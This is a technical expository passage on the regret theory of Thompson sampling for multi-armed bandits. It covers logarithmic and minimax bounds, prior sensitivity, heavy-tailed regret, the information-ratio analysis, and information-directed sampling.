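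Only a proof can cover every set of means and every horizon. In 2010, Scott conjectured that a player who follows the rule always identifies the best arm eventually, but he knew of no theorem showing that its regret was low. A year later, Chapelle and Li counted only two papers that had attempted a theoretical analysis. Both proved convergence in the limit without bounding the regret after a given number of pulls.

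## From 2012: Proofs that the regret is low

In 2011 and 2012, two groups of researchers proved the missing bounds on Thompson sampling's regret. Their theorems treat the arms' true means as fixed, and the player uses the prior only to choose pulls. The theorems can therefore be compared directly with those about UCB, which has no prior.

### What the theorems guarantee

Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, gave the first logarithmic bound. For two arms whose mean rewards differ by Δ, and a player who starts with uniform priors, regret is at most of order

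$$\frac{\ln T}{\Delta}+\frac{1}{\Delta^3}$$

A proof for Bernoulli arms also covers arms whose rewards lie anywhere between 0 and 1. After a reward of 0.7, the player flips a coin that comes up heads with probability 0.7, and records heads as a success and tails as a failure. Averaged over the arm's rewards, the chance of heads equals the arm's mean, so the recorded outcomes are those of a Bernoulli arm with the same mean.

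With more than two arms, their bound was much looser. If there are ten arms and nine have a mean reward 0.1 below the best arm's, the bound is 810,000 ln T up to a constant factor, while the corresponding bound for UCB1 is 720 ln T.

Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, then proved that the rule is optimal over long horizons. For Bernoulli arms with uniform priors and a single best arm, and for every ε above zero, regret satisfies

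$$R_T \;\le\; (1+\varepsilon)\sum_{a:\,\mu_a<\mu^*}\frac{(\mu^*-\mu_a)\,(\ln T+\ln\ln T)}{d(\mu_a,\mu^*)}+C$$

Here d is the divergence from the Lai–Robbins bound. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, regret grows at the slowest rate the bound allows. C does not depend on T, but it depends on ε and the means, and it grows without limit as ε shrinks. Assuming a single best arm is harmless, because Agrawal and Goyal had shown that adding another equally good arm can only lower the regret.

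The Lai–Robbins bound applies to fixed means and a very long horizon. A player who doesn't know the means may also want a bound that covers the worst case. In *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, Agrawal and Goyal (2012) proved that with K arms and uniform priors, regret over T rounds is at most a constant times √(KT ln T), whatever the means are. No policy can guarantee regret below order √(KT), so this bound is within a factor of order √(ln T) of the best possible. The paper also gives a second proof that Thompson sampling matches the Lai–Robbins bound.

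In the published version of *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, Agrawal and Goyal (2013) added a variant with Gaussian beliefs. After k pulls of an arm, the player draws from a bell curve with variance 1/(k + 1), centred close to the arm's average reward. The rewards can have any distribution between 0 and 1. With K arms and T pulls, regret is at most of order √(KT ln K) when T is at least K. They also proved that regret reaches this order on some problems. The factor √(ln K) is small, about 2.1 with 100 arms.

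### Where the wasted pulls come from

The usual proof for UCB relies on the best arm's index being almost always above its true mean. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that this fails for Thompson sampling, where the best arm's draw is below its true mean about half the time, however much data the player has. Agrawal and Goyal give a more extreme case, in which the player has never pulled the best arm. Its draw is then uniform between 0 and 1, so a worse arm with a success rate of 0.5 has the higher draw about half the time, even if the player has pulled that worse arm a million times.

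The proof in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* sorts the pulls of a worse arm using two thresholds between its success rate and the best arm's. If those rates are 0.5 and 0.6, the thresholds could be 0.52 and 0.58.

Thompson sampling sometimes pulls the worse arm while that arm's observed average reward is above 0.52. The observed average quickly gets close to the true mean, so the expected number of such pulls is at most about 1,250 here, whatever the horizon.

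In other pulls, the average is below 0.52 but the draw is above 0.58. The posterior narrows as the player pulls the arm, and after ln T/d(0.52, 0.58) pulls, or about 137 ln T, such a draw has probability at most about 1/T per round. The player therefore makes at most about 137 ln T such pulls.

That leaves the pulls in which the worse arm's draw was below 0.58 and it won anyway. This can happen only if the best arm's draw was even lower. Let p be the probability that the best arm's draw is above 0.58. In the rounds where the worse arm's draw is below the threshold, the best arm wins with probability at least p, and the worse arm wins with probability at most 1 − p. So for every pull of the best arm, there are on average at most

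$$\frac{1-p}{p}=\frac1p-1$$

such pulls of the worse arm. This is the expected number of failures before the first success when each attempt succeeds with probability p. The formula applies to the whole wait, because p changes only when the player pulls the best arm and gets a new reward from it.

The proof bounds the total by adding up the expected waits after each pull of the best arm. After many pulls, that arm's posterior is narrow and centred near 0.6, and p is close to 1. Agrawal and Goyal show that the expected wait shrinks exponentially with the number of pulls, so the sum stays below a constant however large T is.

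Only the high draws from the worse arm therefore contribute a term that grows with T. Moving the thresholds closer to 0.5 and 0.6 lowers that term's coefficient from 137 towards the Lai–Robbins value of 49. But it also raises the constants, since an average strays above 0.501 much more often than above 0.52. With the thresholds at 0.52 and 0.58 and T = 10,000, the bounds on the first two kinds of pull already add up to about 2,500 pulls of the worse arm, while the Lai–Robbins formula gives 451. The total bound is close to the Lai–Robbins value only when T is so large that the constants no longer matter.

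Kaufmann and colleagues handle the same difficulty differently. They prove that, for some b between 0 and 1, the player has very probably pulled the best arm at least t^b times by round t. After that many pulls, the arm's posterior samples stay close to its true mean, and an argument like the one for UCB works.

### How long an underrated arm waits

The waits are easy to calculate when beliefs are Gaussian. If bad luck has pushed the best arm's posterior mean z standard deviations below the threshold, a draw from that arm's posterior exceeds the threshold with probability p = 1 − Φ(z).

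| Standard deviations below the threshold | Chance p of a high draw, per round | Expected wait, (1 − p)/p | Chance of luck at least this bad | Chance times wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.159 | 5 | 0.023 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 43 | 0.0013 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 740 | 0.00003 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 32,000 | 0.0000003 | 0.01 |

The last two columns assume a flat prior, a correct noise variance and a best arm whose true mean is one standard deviation above the threshold. If that arm's sample mean is 3 standard deviations below the threshold, it is 4 standard deviations below the true mean.

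A greedy player would wait forever in every row. Under Thompson sampling, the wait is finite but grows steeply, roughly like e^(z²/2). The chance of such bad luck falls slightly faster than the wait grows, so the products in the last column shrink and the average wait stays small. Several of the rule's weaknesses come from how small this difference in rates is.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Adaptive Posterior Sampling Algorithms for Bandits*, study Thompson sampling with Gaussian beliefs for rewards between 0 and 1. They prove that, averaged over the data, the best arm needs at most 29 extra posterior draws to get one above the midpoint between its true mean and the worse arm's, however few pulls it has had. Agrawal and Goyal's earlier analysis gave a bound of about e^64.

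With the old figure, the regret bound that depends on the gaps between the means was too large to be informative for any horizon below about 10³⁰ pulls. Hu and colleagues reduced the main coefficient to 1,270. For two arms whose means differ by 0.1, the new bound still exceeds the regret from always pulling the worse arm until the horizon reaches about 1.2 million pulls. The theorems establish how regret grows, but they don't explain the low regret measured in experiments with a few thousand pulls.

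### Optimism some of the time

The waiting argument shows that a player doesn't need UCB's optimism about every arm in every round. It's enough for the best arm's draw to be high in a reasonable fraction of rounds, because the player will probably pull that arm in each such round, and each pull improves the estimate.

The argument also does not require the draw to come from a correct posterior. The version with Gaussian beliefs treats rewards between 0 and 1 as Gaussian with variance 1. The true variance of such rewards is at most 1/4, so the player's beliefs are at least twice as wide as they should be, but the guarantee still holds.

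Abeille and Lazaric (2016), in *Linear Thompson Sampling Revisited*, make this explicit for linear problems. There each arm has a known list of d features, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights θ* are unknown and the same for all arms, so a pull of one arm is informative about the others. The player estimates the weights by least squares and perturbs the estimate at random:

$$\tilde\theta_t=\hat\theta_t+\beta_t V_t^{-1/2}\eta_t$$

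The matrix V_t records how much data the player has in each direction, and β_t sets the size of an ellipsoidal confidence region around the estimate. The player then pulls the arm that is best under the perturbed weights. The random vector η_t can have any distribution that meets two conditions. Its component in every direction must be at least 1 with some fixed probability, which makes the draw optimistic often enough. Its length must rarely be much more than √d, which keeps the player from pulling very bad arms. A Gaussian and a uniform distribution on a ball of radius √d both meet these conditions.

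Their proof uses the fact that pulling the arm that is best under optimistic weights gives information about exactly the directions in which errors would cause large regret. An optimistic draw therefore limits the regret of later rounds in which the draw is not optimistic. Since optimistic draws occur with a fixed probability, these later rounds can't accumulate much regret in total.

Abeille and Lazaric's regret bound is of order d^(3/2)√T up to logarithms, which is a factor of √d larger than the d√T of a UCB-style policy. To be optimistic, the draw may have to reach the edge of the confidence region in one particular direction, which the player doesn't know. A random vector of length 1 in d dimensions typically has a component of only about 1/√d in any given direction, so the player must stretch the draw by √d to reach the edge, and this stretches it in every other direction too. With 100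 features, this factor is 10.

In return, the randomised policy needs less computation each round, because it only has to find the best arm for one set of weights, while the UCB-style policy has to search over arms and weights together. The theorem covers a version with deliberately widened draws, so it doesn't show that sampling from the exact posterior would give the same regret at fixed weights.

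Hu and colleagues use the same idea to draw fewer samples. In one of their algorithms, the player makes a batch of draws for an arm, keeps the largest and uses it until the arm's next pull. The largest draw is almost always optimistic. With batches of roughly √T draws, they prove a regret bound of order K ln T/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the best arm and the others. With batches of about ln T draws, the bound has an extra factor of ln T.

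In the proofs, low regret comes from the width of the distribution and the repeated chance of a high draw. Pulling each arm with exactly the probability that it is best has no special role, though this property makes the analysis much shorter when regret is averaged over the prior.

### When a standard prior breaks the guarantee

If the width of the posterior is what matters, a prior that makes it too narrow should hurt performance. Honda and Takemura (2013), in *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors*, found this for Gaussian arms with unknown means and variances. They considered priors in which the density of an arm's variance σ² is proportional to (σ²)^(−1−α), so a larger α gives more weight to small variances.

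The best achievable regret for this problem is higher than with known variances, because the player also has to rule out that an arm is good but noisy. If a worse arm's mean is one noise standard deviation below the best arm's, the player needs to pull it about 2.9 ln T times instead of 2 ln T.

| Prior | α | Thompson sampling's regret |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the variance | −1 | Matches the lower bound |
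| Uniform over the standard deviation | −1/2 | Matches the lower bound |
| Reference prior | 0 | Can miss the lower bound |
| Jeffreys prior | 1/2 | Can grow as a power of T |

The last two priors are standard choices for someone who wants the prior to contain as little information as possible. The Jeffreys prior does not fail for Bernoulli arms. Honda and Takemura proved the failures for two arms in the easier case where the player already knows the worse one, so the failures can't come from difficulty in learning about that arm.

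Thompson sampling with the Jeffreys prior can go wrong after two unlucky rewards. Suppose the known arm gives a reward of 0.5 and the best arm's rewards have mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The player's first two rewards from the best arm happen to be 0.20 and 0.22. Because they are low and very close together, the player concludes that the arm is poor and has hardly any noise. The probability of drawing a mean above 0.5 for that arm is then about 0.0003, so the expected wait before the player tries it again is over 3,000 rounds. The first two rewards average below 0.5 and lie within 0.02 of each other in about one in 370 experiments.

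Even closer pairs are rarer but cause longer waits. After two pulls, the chance of a wait longer than x rounds falls only as 1/√x, so the expected loss over T rounds grows at least as fast as √T. With the uniform prior over the variance, Honda and Takemura's algorithm starts with five pulls of each arm, after which the chance of a wait longer than x rounds falls as 1/x².

Honda and Takemura suggest that the standard priors could still be a good choice for a player who only wants a good result with high probability. The high expected regret comes from a small probability of an enormous loss, and in most runs the player does well.

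### Rare, very large losses

Thompson sampling can, on rare occasions, have very large regret even with ordinary priors. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, studied the whole distribution of regret for policies that match the Lai–Robbins bound, including Thompson sampling. For Gaussian arms with a known variance, the probability that regret exceeds x is 1/x, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of x, for x from a small power of T up to a fraction of T.

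The 1/x tail comes from the waiting times. An average that is z standard deviations too low has a probability of about e^(−z²/2) and causes a wait of about e^(z²/2) rounds, so a wait of x rounds has a probability of about 1/x. The tail could hardly be heavier, because if a regret of order T had a probability much above (ln T)/T, that alone would push the expected regret above order ln T.

Suppose two Gaussian arms differ by 1, the noise has standard deviation 1 and the player makes T = 10,000 pulls. Regret is usually close to 2 ln T, or about 18. According to Fan and Glynn's *The Typical Behavior of Bandit Algorithms* (2022), its typical fluctuations follow a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of about 9. But very roughly one run in a thousand has a regret above 1,000, and a simulation with 100 runs would miss such a run about nine times out of ten. Fan and Glynn also show that the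 expected square of regret grows at least about as fast as T, even though expected regret grows like ln T.

They show that bad early luck on the best arm causes these losses. In runs with very large regret, the worse arms' averages are close to their true means. About ln T unlucky rewards are enough to make the best arm look bad for most of the experiment. Making a worse arm look good for that long would take about T lucky rewards, because the player keeps pulling it and would otherwise discover the mistake.

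For Bernoulli arms, the tail is lighter, because no arm can look worse than one that has failed every time. After k straight failures, an arm with a uniform prior has a draw above μ₂, the worse arm's success rate, with probability (1 − μ₂)^(k+1). The chance of k straight failures is (1 − μ₁)^k, where μ₁ is the best arm's success rate. Combining the two gives a probability of about x^(−κ) for a wait longer than x, with

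$$\kappa=\frac{\ln(1-\mu_1)}{\ln(1-\mu_2)}$$

κ is the exponent in Fan and Glynn's lower bound on the tail of the regret distribution. With success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, κ is about 22, and large losses are practically impossible. With rates of 0.6 and 0.5, κ is 1.3, and it approaches 1 as the arms become more alike.

The bound applies to every policy that is optimal in the Lai–Robbins sense, not just Thompson sampling. Panda and Agrawal (2026) write out its proof for general classes of rewards in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*. They also show that a UCB policy built from the divergence has exactly this tail when the rewards can take only finitely many values. To keep expected regret as low as possible, a policy has to give up on a bad-looking arm as early as it can without raising its average regret, and sometimes that arm is the best one.

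Takeno and Iwazaki (2026) show in *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* that some risk remains even when the player has the right prior. They study Gaussian-process Thompson sampling, a method for finding the maximum of a function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate. The prior is over whole functions, and the values at different inputs are correlated.

Their example has two inputs, so it is a bandit with two arms. Each arm's mean has a standard Gaussian prior, the two means have correlation 1/2, and the true means are drawn from this prior. They prove that regret is at least T/2 with probability at least c/T¹⁷, for some positive constant c.

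The proof uses the rare cases where both means are extremely high, the second arm's mean is higher by at least 1, and the player starts with the first arm. For T = 1,000, both means would have to be more than 10 standard deviations above their prior expected values. Since the correlation is 1/2, the player's estimate for the untried arm is always half the estimate for the tried one, so the tried arm looks far better and the player almost never tries the other.

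Takeno and Iwazaki say that an exponent of 17 is not evidence of trouble in practice. The UCB version of the method has a regret bound that holds with probability 1 − δ and grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. The example shows that Thompson sampling can't match this guarantee in general. Earlier papers had reported a logarithmic bound for Thompson sampling, but Takeno and Iwazaki identify a step in those papers' arguments that may not hold.

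They also bound the expected square of the regret, which improves the known guarantee. With failure probability δ, the regret bound grows like 1/√δ instead of 1/δ, so for δ = 1% the factor is 10 instead of 100.

### Exploring more than the average requires

The proposed repairs all make the player explore more. Honda and Takemura do this by changing the prior, which doesn't raise the leading term of the regret. A prior that gives more weight to large variances widens the posterior when there are few data, which is when rewards that happen to be similar can mislead the player.

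Fan and Glynn's repair, which they work out for UCB, increases exploration throughout. If the player multiplies the exploration term by 1 + b, the probability of a regret above x falls from about 1/x to about x^(−(1+b)), and the expected regret rises by the same factor of 1 + b. Doubling the exploration in the example above would raise typical regret from about 18 to 37 and cut the chance of a regret above 1,000 from roughly one in a thousand to one in a million. Many people would accept that exchange in a clinical trial.

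For Thompson sampling, the natural counterpart is to assume a larger noise variance than the true one. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles*, calculate its effect on expected regret for two Gaussian arms and a flat prior. Let σ² be the true variance, v the assumed one and Δ the difference between the means. Over long horizons, regret behaves like

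$$R_T\approx\begin{cases}T^{\,1-v/\sigma^2} & \text{if } v<\sigma^2\\[4pt] \dfrac{2v}{\Delta}\,\ln T & \text{if } v\ge\sigma^2\end{cases}$$

where the first line gives only the power of T. Assuming twice the true variance doubles the regret. Assuming half of it raises the regret from order ln T to about √T.

The waiting times also explain the first line. A player who assumes too little noise gives unlucky results too much weight, so an average that is z true standard errors too low looks to the player zσ/√v standard deviations too low. The wait becomes about e^(z²σ²/2v) rounds, while the probability of the bad luck is still about e^(−z²/2). The chance of a wait longer than x is then about x^(−v/σ²). Since no wait can last longer than T, the average wait is about T^(1−v/σ²). By the same reasoning, assuming too much noise should make the tail lighter than 1/x, just as extra exploration does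 for UCB. Takeno and Iwazaki conjecture that widening the posterior would give Gaussian-process Thompson sampling a bound that is logarithmic in 1/δ, but nobody has proved it for their setting.

Over long horizons, expected regret is thus lowest when the assumed variance equals the true variance, but it is much higher if the assumed variance is even slightly too low. In practice, the player has to estimate the variance, and an estimate from limited data is often too low.

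Guo and colleagues study the common practice of choosing such settings by fitting a simulator to earlier data and picking the setting that does best in it. Using a single simulator means treating its estimate of the noise as exact. They recommend fitting many simulators to resampled versions of the data and picking the setting with the best average result. Low settings do much worse than the best setting in simulators with high noise, while high settings do only slightly worse in those with low noise, so the average favours more exploration. In simulations with 25 earlier observations, a gap of 1 between the means, a noise standard deviation of 3 and 5,000 pulls, their method lowered both the average regret and its variation between runs.

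## From 2013: Explanations from probability matching and information

The exact posterior matters when researchers average regret over the prior, because the player's beliefs are then correct on average, but it has no special role in the proofs for fixed means. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy used this to explain the rule's success in two ways, by linking it to UCB and by comparing the regret from each pull with what the player learns from it. Both explanations cover any prior, including those where pulling one arm gives information about the others.

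### Confidence bounds that nobody computes

The player does not know which arm is best, so under the player's beliefs the best arm A* is random. Thompson sampling makes the pulled arm A_t random too, and probability matching means that A_t and A* have the same distribution given the results so far. Russo and Van Roy (2013) use this in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* to show that if every arm has a score that depends only on past results, the expected score of the pulled arm equals that of the best arm.

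In the earlier example, arm 1 has failed once and arm 2 has succeeded once, so arm 2 is best with probability 5/6. If arm 1 has a score of 0.8 and arm 2 a score of 0.9, the expected score is 5/6 × 0.9 + 1/6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.88, both for the arm the player pulls and for the arm that is really best.

Now let the score be an upper confidence bound U_t(k). Since U_t(A_t) and U_t(A*) have the same expectation, adding the first and subtracting the second leaves the expected regret unchanged:

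$$BR_T=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U_t(A_t)-\theta_{A_t}\big]+\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\theta_{A^*}-U_t(A^*)\big]$$

The first sum adds up how far the bound lies above the true mean of each pulled arm. These distances shrink as the player pulls the arms. The second sum is positive only if the best arm's mean is above its upper bound, which rarely happens if the bound is good.

The same two sums limit the regret of a UCB player, but only for the bound U_t that the player uses, because the argument relies on the player pulling the arm with the highest U_t. Under Thompson sampling, the player never computes a bound and the equation holds for every possible U_t, so whoever writes the proof can choose the one that gives the best result.

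For K arms with rewards between 0 and 1, Russo and Van Roy choose the arm's average reward plus √((2 + 6 ln T)/n), where n is the number of times the player has pulled it. An arm that the player pulls N times then contributes widths proportional to 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N, which is at most 2√N. Adding this up over the arms gives

$$BR_T\;\le\;2K+4\sqrt{KT\,(2+6\ln T)}$$

With two arms and a million pulls, the bound is about 0.05 per pull. With two arms and 1,000 pulls, it is 1,183 in total, which is more than the player could lose, so the bound describes how regret grows but is useless for short experiments. Bubeck and Liu later combined the same equation with a sharper confidence bound and removed the logarithm, giving a regret bound of 14√(KT). They also showed that for some priors every policy has a Bayesian regret of at least √(KT)/20.

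For linear problems with d features, the argument also gives a regret bound of order d√T, up to a logarithmic factor, for Thompson sampling with the exact posterior, averaged over the prior. This matches the bound for UCB-style policies and is smaller by a factor of √d than Abeille and Lazaric's bound for fixed weights.

### When good bounds are hard to construct

Badly shaped confidence bounds hurt the performance of UCB, a problem Thompson sampling avoids. Russo and colleagues simulated a site that picks 100 of 1,000 items to show each visitor. The visitor reads down the list and clicks on the first attractive item, if any. Each item attracts visitors with its own unknown probability, about 2% on average. Over 20,000 visitors, a UCB1-style policy lost 1,223 clicks and Thompson sampling lost 72.

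The UCB player scores a list as if all 100 items were as attractive as the data allow, although the player is very unlikely to have underestimated all of them at once. In a posterior sample some items come out too high and others too low, so the list's score is more realistic. Shrinking the UCB bonus to a twentieth of its size reduced the loss to 115 clicks, the lowest of any setting tried. With 50 items and lists of ten, however, the best UCB setting lost 160 clicks and Thompson sampling lost 183. Whether Thompson sampling does better therefore depends on the problem, but it needed no tuning in either case.

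All of this assumes that the means come from the player's prior. Russo and Van Roy show that if they come from a different prior, Bayesian regret is at most what it would be if the player's prior were correct, multiplied by the largest ratio of the true prior density to the player's. A prior that makes some sets of means a hundred times too unlikely can therefore raise the bound a hundredfold. In Liu and Li's problem with two candidates, the same mistake raised regret only about tenfold.

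### Regret and information

The confidence-bound argument shows that Thompson sampling performs about as well as a well-designed UCB policy, but it does not explain why either works. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) gives an explanation that does not use confidence bounds.

They measure the player's uncertainty about which arm is best by its entropy. If α_k is the posterior probability that arm k is best, the entropy is

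$$H=-\sum_k \alpha_k\ln\alpha_k$$

The entropy of the player's belief about which arm is best is zero when the player is certain and ln K when all K arms are equally likely to be best, which is 0.69 for two arms and 2.30 for ten. The information in a pull is the amount by which the player expects the pull to reduce this entropy.

The information ratio compares the cost of a pull with this gain. Let Δ_t be the expected regret of the next pull and I_t its expected information. Then

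$$\Gamma_t=\frac{\Delta_t^{\,2}}{I_t}$$

With two untried Bernoulli arms and uniform priors, the better arm has an expected success rate of 2/3, while the player's pull succeeds with probability 1/2, so the expected regret is 1/6. A success raises the probability that the pulled arm is the better one to 2/3, and a failure lowers it to 1/3. Either way, the entropy of which arm is better falls from 0.693 to 0.637. The ratio of squared expected regret to this reduction in entropy is (1/6)²/0.057, or 0.49. After one failure on arm 1 and one success on arm 2, the ratio falls to 0.26.

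The greedy policy can have an infinite ratio. In the opening example, where a known arm pays 0.4 and a new arm has failed once, the greedy player keeps pulling the known arm, so it has an expected regret of 0.072 in every round and learns nothing. Thompson sampling has a higher expected regret on the next pull, 0.096, but it gains 0.032 nats of information on average, so its ratio is 0.096²/0.032 ≈ 0.29.

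### Why the ratio stays below K/2

Russo and Van Roy prove that Thompson sampling's information ratio never exceeds K/2 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, whatever the player has seen. Write m_k for arm k's posterior mean, and m_{k|j} for what that mean would be if the player learned that arm j is the best. The best arm's expected reward is the average of m_{k|k}, weighted by the probabilities α_k. The pulled arm's expected reward is the average of m_k with the same weights, because of probability matching. The difference is

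$$\Delta_t=\sum_k\alpha_k\,(m_{k|k}-m_k)$$

A pull of arm k is informative if the rewards the player expects from it depend on which arm is best. A standard inequality, Pinsker's, turns differences between means into a minimum amount of information:

$$I_t\;\ge\;2\sum_k\sum_j\alpha_k\alpha_j\,(m_{k|j}-m_k)^2\;\ge\;2\sum_k\alpha_k^2\,(m_{k|k}-m_k)^2$$

The last step keeps only the terms with j = k. The square of a sum of K numbers is at most K times the sum of their squares, so Δ_t² is at most K/2 times I_t.

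The same differences appear in both formulas. If learning that arm k is best would hardly change the player's estimate of it, the player has little to lose by not knowing. If it would change the estimate a lot, pulling arm k is a good test of whether it is best. The player pulls each arm in proportion to its chance of being best, so it most often tests the arms where not knowing is most likely to cause a loss.

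### Adding up the information

The player's total expected information over all T rounds cannot exceed H, the entropy of the prior over the best arm, since entropy cannot fall below zero. The expected regret of each pull is at most √(K/2 × I_t). For a fixed total of information, the sum of these square roots is largest when every round contributes the same amount, H/T. This gives

$$BR_T\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{K\,H\,T}{2}}$$

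For two arms with uniform priors, K/2 is 1 and H is 0.693. Over 1,000 pulls, the worst case is learning 0.000693 per round and losing √0.000693 = 0.026 each time, or about 26 in total. If the player learned everything in the first ten rounds, the same calculation would give a loss of 2.6.

The player loses a lot only in rounds where they also learn a lot about which arm is best, and the total they can learn is limited. With two arms, a round with an expected regret of 0.1 must give the player at least 0.01 nats of information, so they can expect at most 69 such rounds, however long the experiment lasts.

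The bound is much lower than 1,183, and it is smaller than Bubeck and Liu's for any realistic number of arms, but it is still loose. For ten Bernoulli arms with uniform priors and 1,000 pulls, it gives 107, while simulated regret is about 28. It also grows like √T, whereas the best possible Bayesian regret under uniform priors grows like (ln T)². For two arms and a million pulls, the bound is 833, while Kaufmann's long-run formula gives 32. The bound is loose because it covers every prior, including those under which the arms are nearly equal and hard to tell apart.

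### Prior knowledge and related arms

Because the bound depends on entropy, it is tighter when the player starts with some knowledge of which arm is best. If one of two arms already has a 99% chance of being the best, H is 0.056, and the bound for 1,000 pulls falls from 26 to 7.5. The bound also holds from the middle of an experiment onward, because the current posterior is the prior for the remaining rounds.

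Sellke and Slivkins (2020) rely on this kind of guarantee in *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration*. They study a recommendation site whose visitors make their own choices and would rather leave exploring to others. If the arms are independent and the site starts with enough data on each, visitors do best by following Thompson sampling's recommendations. Persuading them then adds regret only during the initial data collection, because Thompson sampling has regret of order √(KT) from any starting point.

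When arms are related, the K/2 in the bound can shrink. For linear problems with d features, the ratio is at most d/2, however many arms there are. With 120 arms and 11 unknown numbers, as in Scott's test of web pages, the bound is smaller by a factor of √(120/11), or 3.3, for a linear model than for 120 unrelated arms. In Scott's simulation, lost conversions fell by a factor of 4.5. If the player sees the reward every arm would have given, the ratio is at most 1/2. The algorithm is the same in all these cases, and the relationships between arms enter through the posterior.

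### An arm that reveals the winner

A ratio below K/2 limits how much regret the player incurs to gain information, but another policy may be able to gain the same information with far less regret. Russo and Van Roy (2014) show this in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* with an example that they admit is somewhat contrived. Suppose one of 100 arms always gives a reward of 1, the others always give 0, and each is equally likely to be the winner. An extra arm gives a reward of 1/(2w), where w is the winner's number. This reward averages only about 0.026, but the player can identify the winner from it.

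One pull of the extra arm would reveal which of the 100 arms is best, but Thompson sampling never pulls it because the extra arm has no chance of being the best. The player tries the 100 arms one at a time, and each failure rules out only one of them. The best arm is equally likely to come at any position in this search, so the player makes 49.5 wrong pulls on average. A UCB player does no better, since the extra arm never has the highest upper bound.

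This is consistent with the regret bound, which allows a loss of 480 over 1,000 pulls. On the first pull, Thompson sampling's information ratio is 0.99²/0.056, or 17.5, well below the limit of 50. The extra arm has a ratio of 0.21.

Their other examples are closer to practice. In one, only one of 128 components produces any reward, and the player doesn't know which but can test blends of them. Thompson sampling tests one component at a time, because the best arm contains only one. Repeatedly testing half of the remaining components has the same expected reward and finds the right one in seven steps. In another example, a shop shows ten products to a customer who belongs to one of 100 types, but the shop doesn't know which. The best display for a known type contains only products of that type, so Thompson sampling always offers ten products of the same type, although a mixed display could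 test ten types at once.

In each of these examples, the player learns most from an arm that cannot be the best. This difficulty does not arise with independent arms, because the only way to learn about an arm is to pull it.

### Information-directed sampling

The same paper proposes to choose the pull probabilities that make the information ratio as small as possible. Let Δ(k) be the expected regret of pulling arm k and g(k) the expected information about which arm is best. Information-directed sampling picks the probabilities q_k that solve

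$$\min_{q}\;\frac{\big(\sum_k q_k\,\Delta(k)\big)^2}{\sum_k q_k\,g(k)}$$

Thompson sampling's probabilities are one of the options, so the minimum is never above Thompson sampling's ratio. The bound √(KHT/2) therefore holds here too. This does not prove that the new policy has lower regret than Thompson sampling, since the two policies lead the player to different posteriors, and minimising the ratio one round at a time need not be best overall. (The next section compares it with a policy that minimises squared regret over all rounds.)

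The player never needs to randomise between more than two arms. Only the total expected regret and the total information matter, and at the minimum all the arms in use lie on a straight line on a plot of information against regret. A mixture of the two arms at the ends of the line can therefore match the regret and information of any mixture of arms on it. The player can find the minimum by solving a simple problem for each pair of arms.

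The random choice is necessary because the policy depends only on the player's beliefs, not on the number of rounds. Suppose one arm is known to pay 1/2 on average, and another pays either 3/4 or 1/4. If a deterministic rule based only on beliefs chooses the known arm at some belief, the player learns nothing and makes the same choice forever. Otherwise, the rule always chooses the uncertain arm, even when that arm is almost certainly bad. In both cases, regret is linear for some prior. UCB1 and the Bayes-optimal policy avoid this without randomising because both use the round number.

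The information a policy values must be about which arm is best, not about everything the player doesn't know. Suppose a shop can display its whole range at no cost. Displaying everything is the best choice from the start, because each customer then finds their favourite. A policy that valued all information about a customer's tastes would hide the favourite to learn their second choice.

### How it differs from Thompson sampling on ordinary arms

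Under the formula, a player with one known arm pulls the uncertain arm with a probability equal to the value per round of learning the truth divided by the expected immediate loss from the pull, capped at 1. In the opening example, after one failure, the value is 0.072 and the loss is 0.067, so the player tries the new arm again at once. The table extends the example to longer runs of failures.

| Failures so far, no successes | Thompson sampling pulls the new arm | Information-directed sampling pulls it |
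|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 100% |
| 2 | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 13.0% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 0.36% | 0.06% |

Information-directed sampling explores more at first and then gives up faster, because the value of the truth depends on how much better the new arm might be, not just on whether it is better. The drawback is a longer wait before retrying a good new arm that has failed by chance. After ten failures, the player waits about 1,700 rounds on average before trying the new arm again, compared with 276 under Thompson sampling.

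With two uncertain arms, the difference can be larger. After one failure on arm 1 and one success on arm 2, pulling either arm gives the same expected information, but arm 2 has much lower expected regret, so information-directed sampling always pulls it. Thompson sampling pulls arm 1 with probability 1/6, which lowers expected reward without providing more information. Its information ratio is 0.26, compared with 0.04 for always pulling arm 2.

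### Simulations and computing time

Russo and Van Roy simulated both policies on problems without revealing arms, where Thompson sampling should do well. They drew the means from the player's prior. The table shows average regret over 2,000 runs. The Bernoulli and Gaussian problems had 1,000 pulls, and the linear problem had 30 arms with five features each. The knowledge gradient, another policy in the comparison, estimates how much the next result would improve the player's best choice and multiplies this by the number of rounds left. An extended version considers pulling the same arm several times in a row.

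| Policy | 10 Bernoulli arms | 10 Gaussian arms | Linear problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-directed sampling (variance version) | 18.1 | 58.4 | 29.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 28.1 | 69.1 | 38.0 |
| Bayes-UCB | 22.8 | 63.8 | 32.9 |
| Knowledge gradient | 51.0 | 65.5 | 33.2 |
| Knowledge gradient, repeated pulls | 18.4 | 50.3 | 30.0 |

The variance version replaces the information gain with how much an arm's expected reward varies depending on which arm is best, which is easier to compute. It satisfies the same K/2 limit, and on the Bernoulli problem the exact version did equally well, with 18.0.

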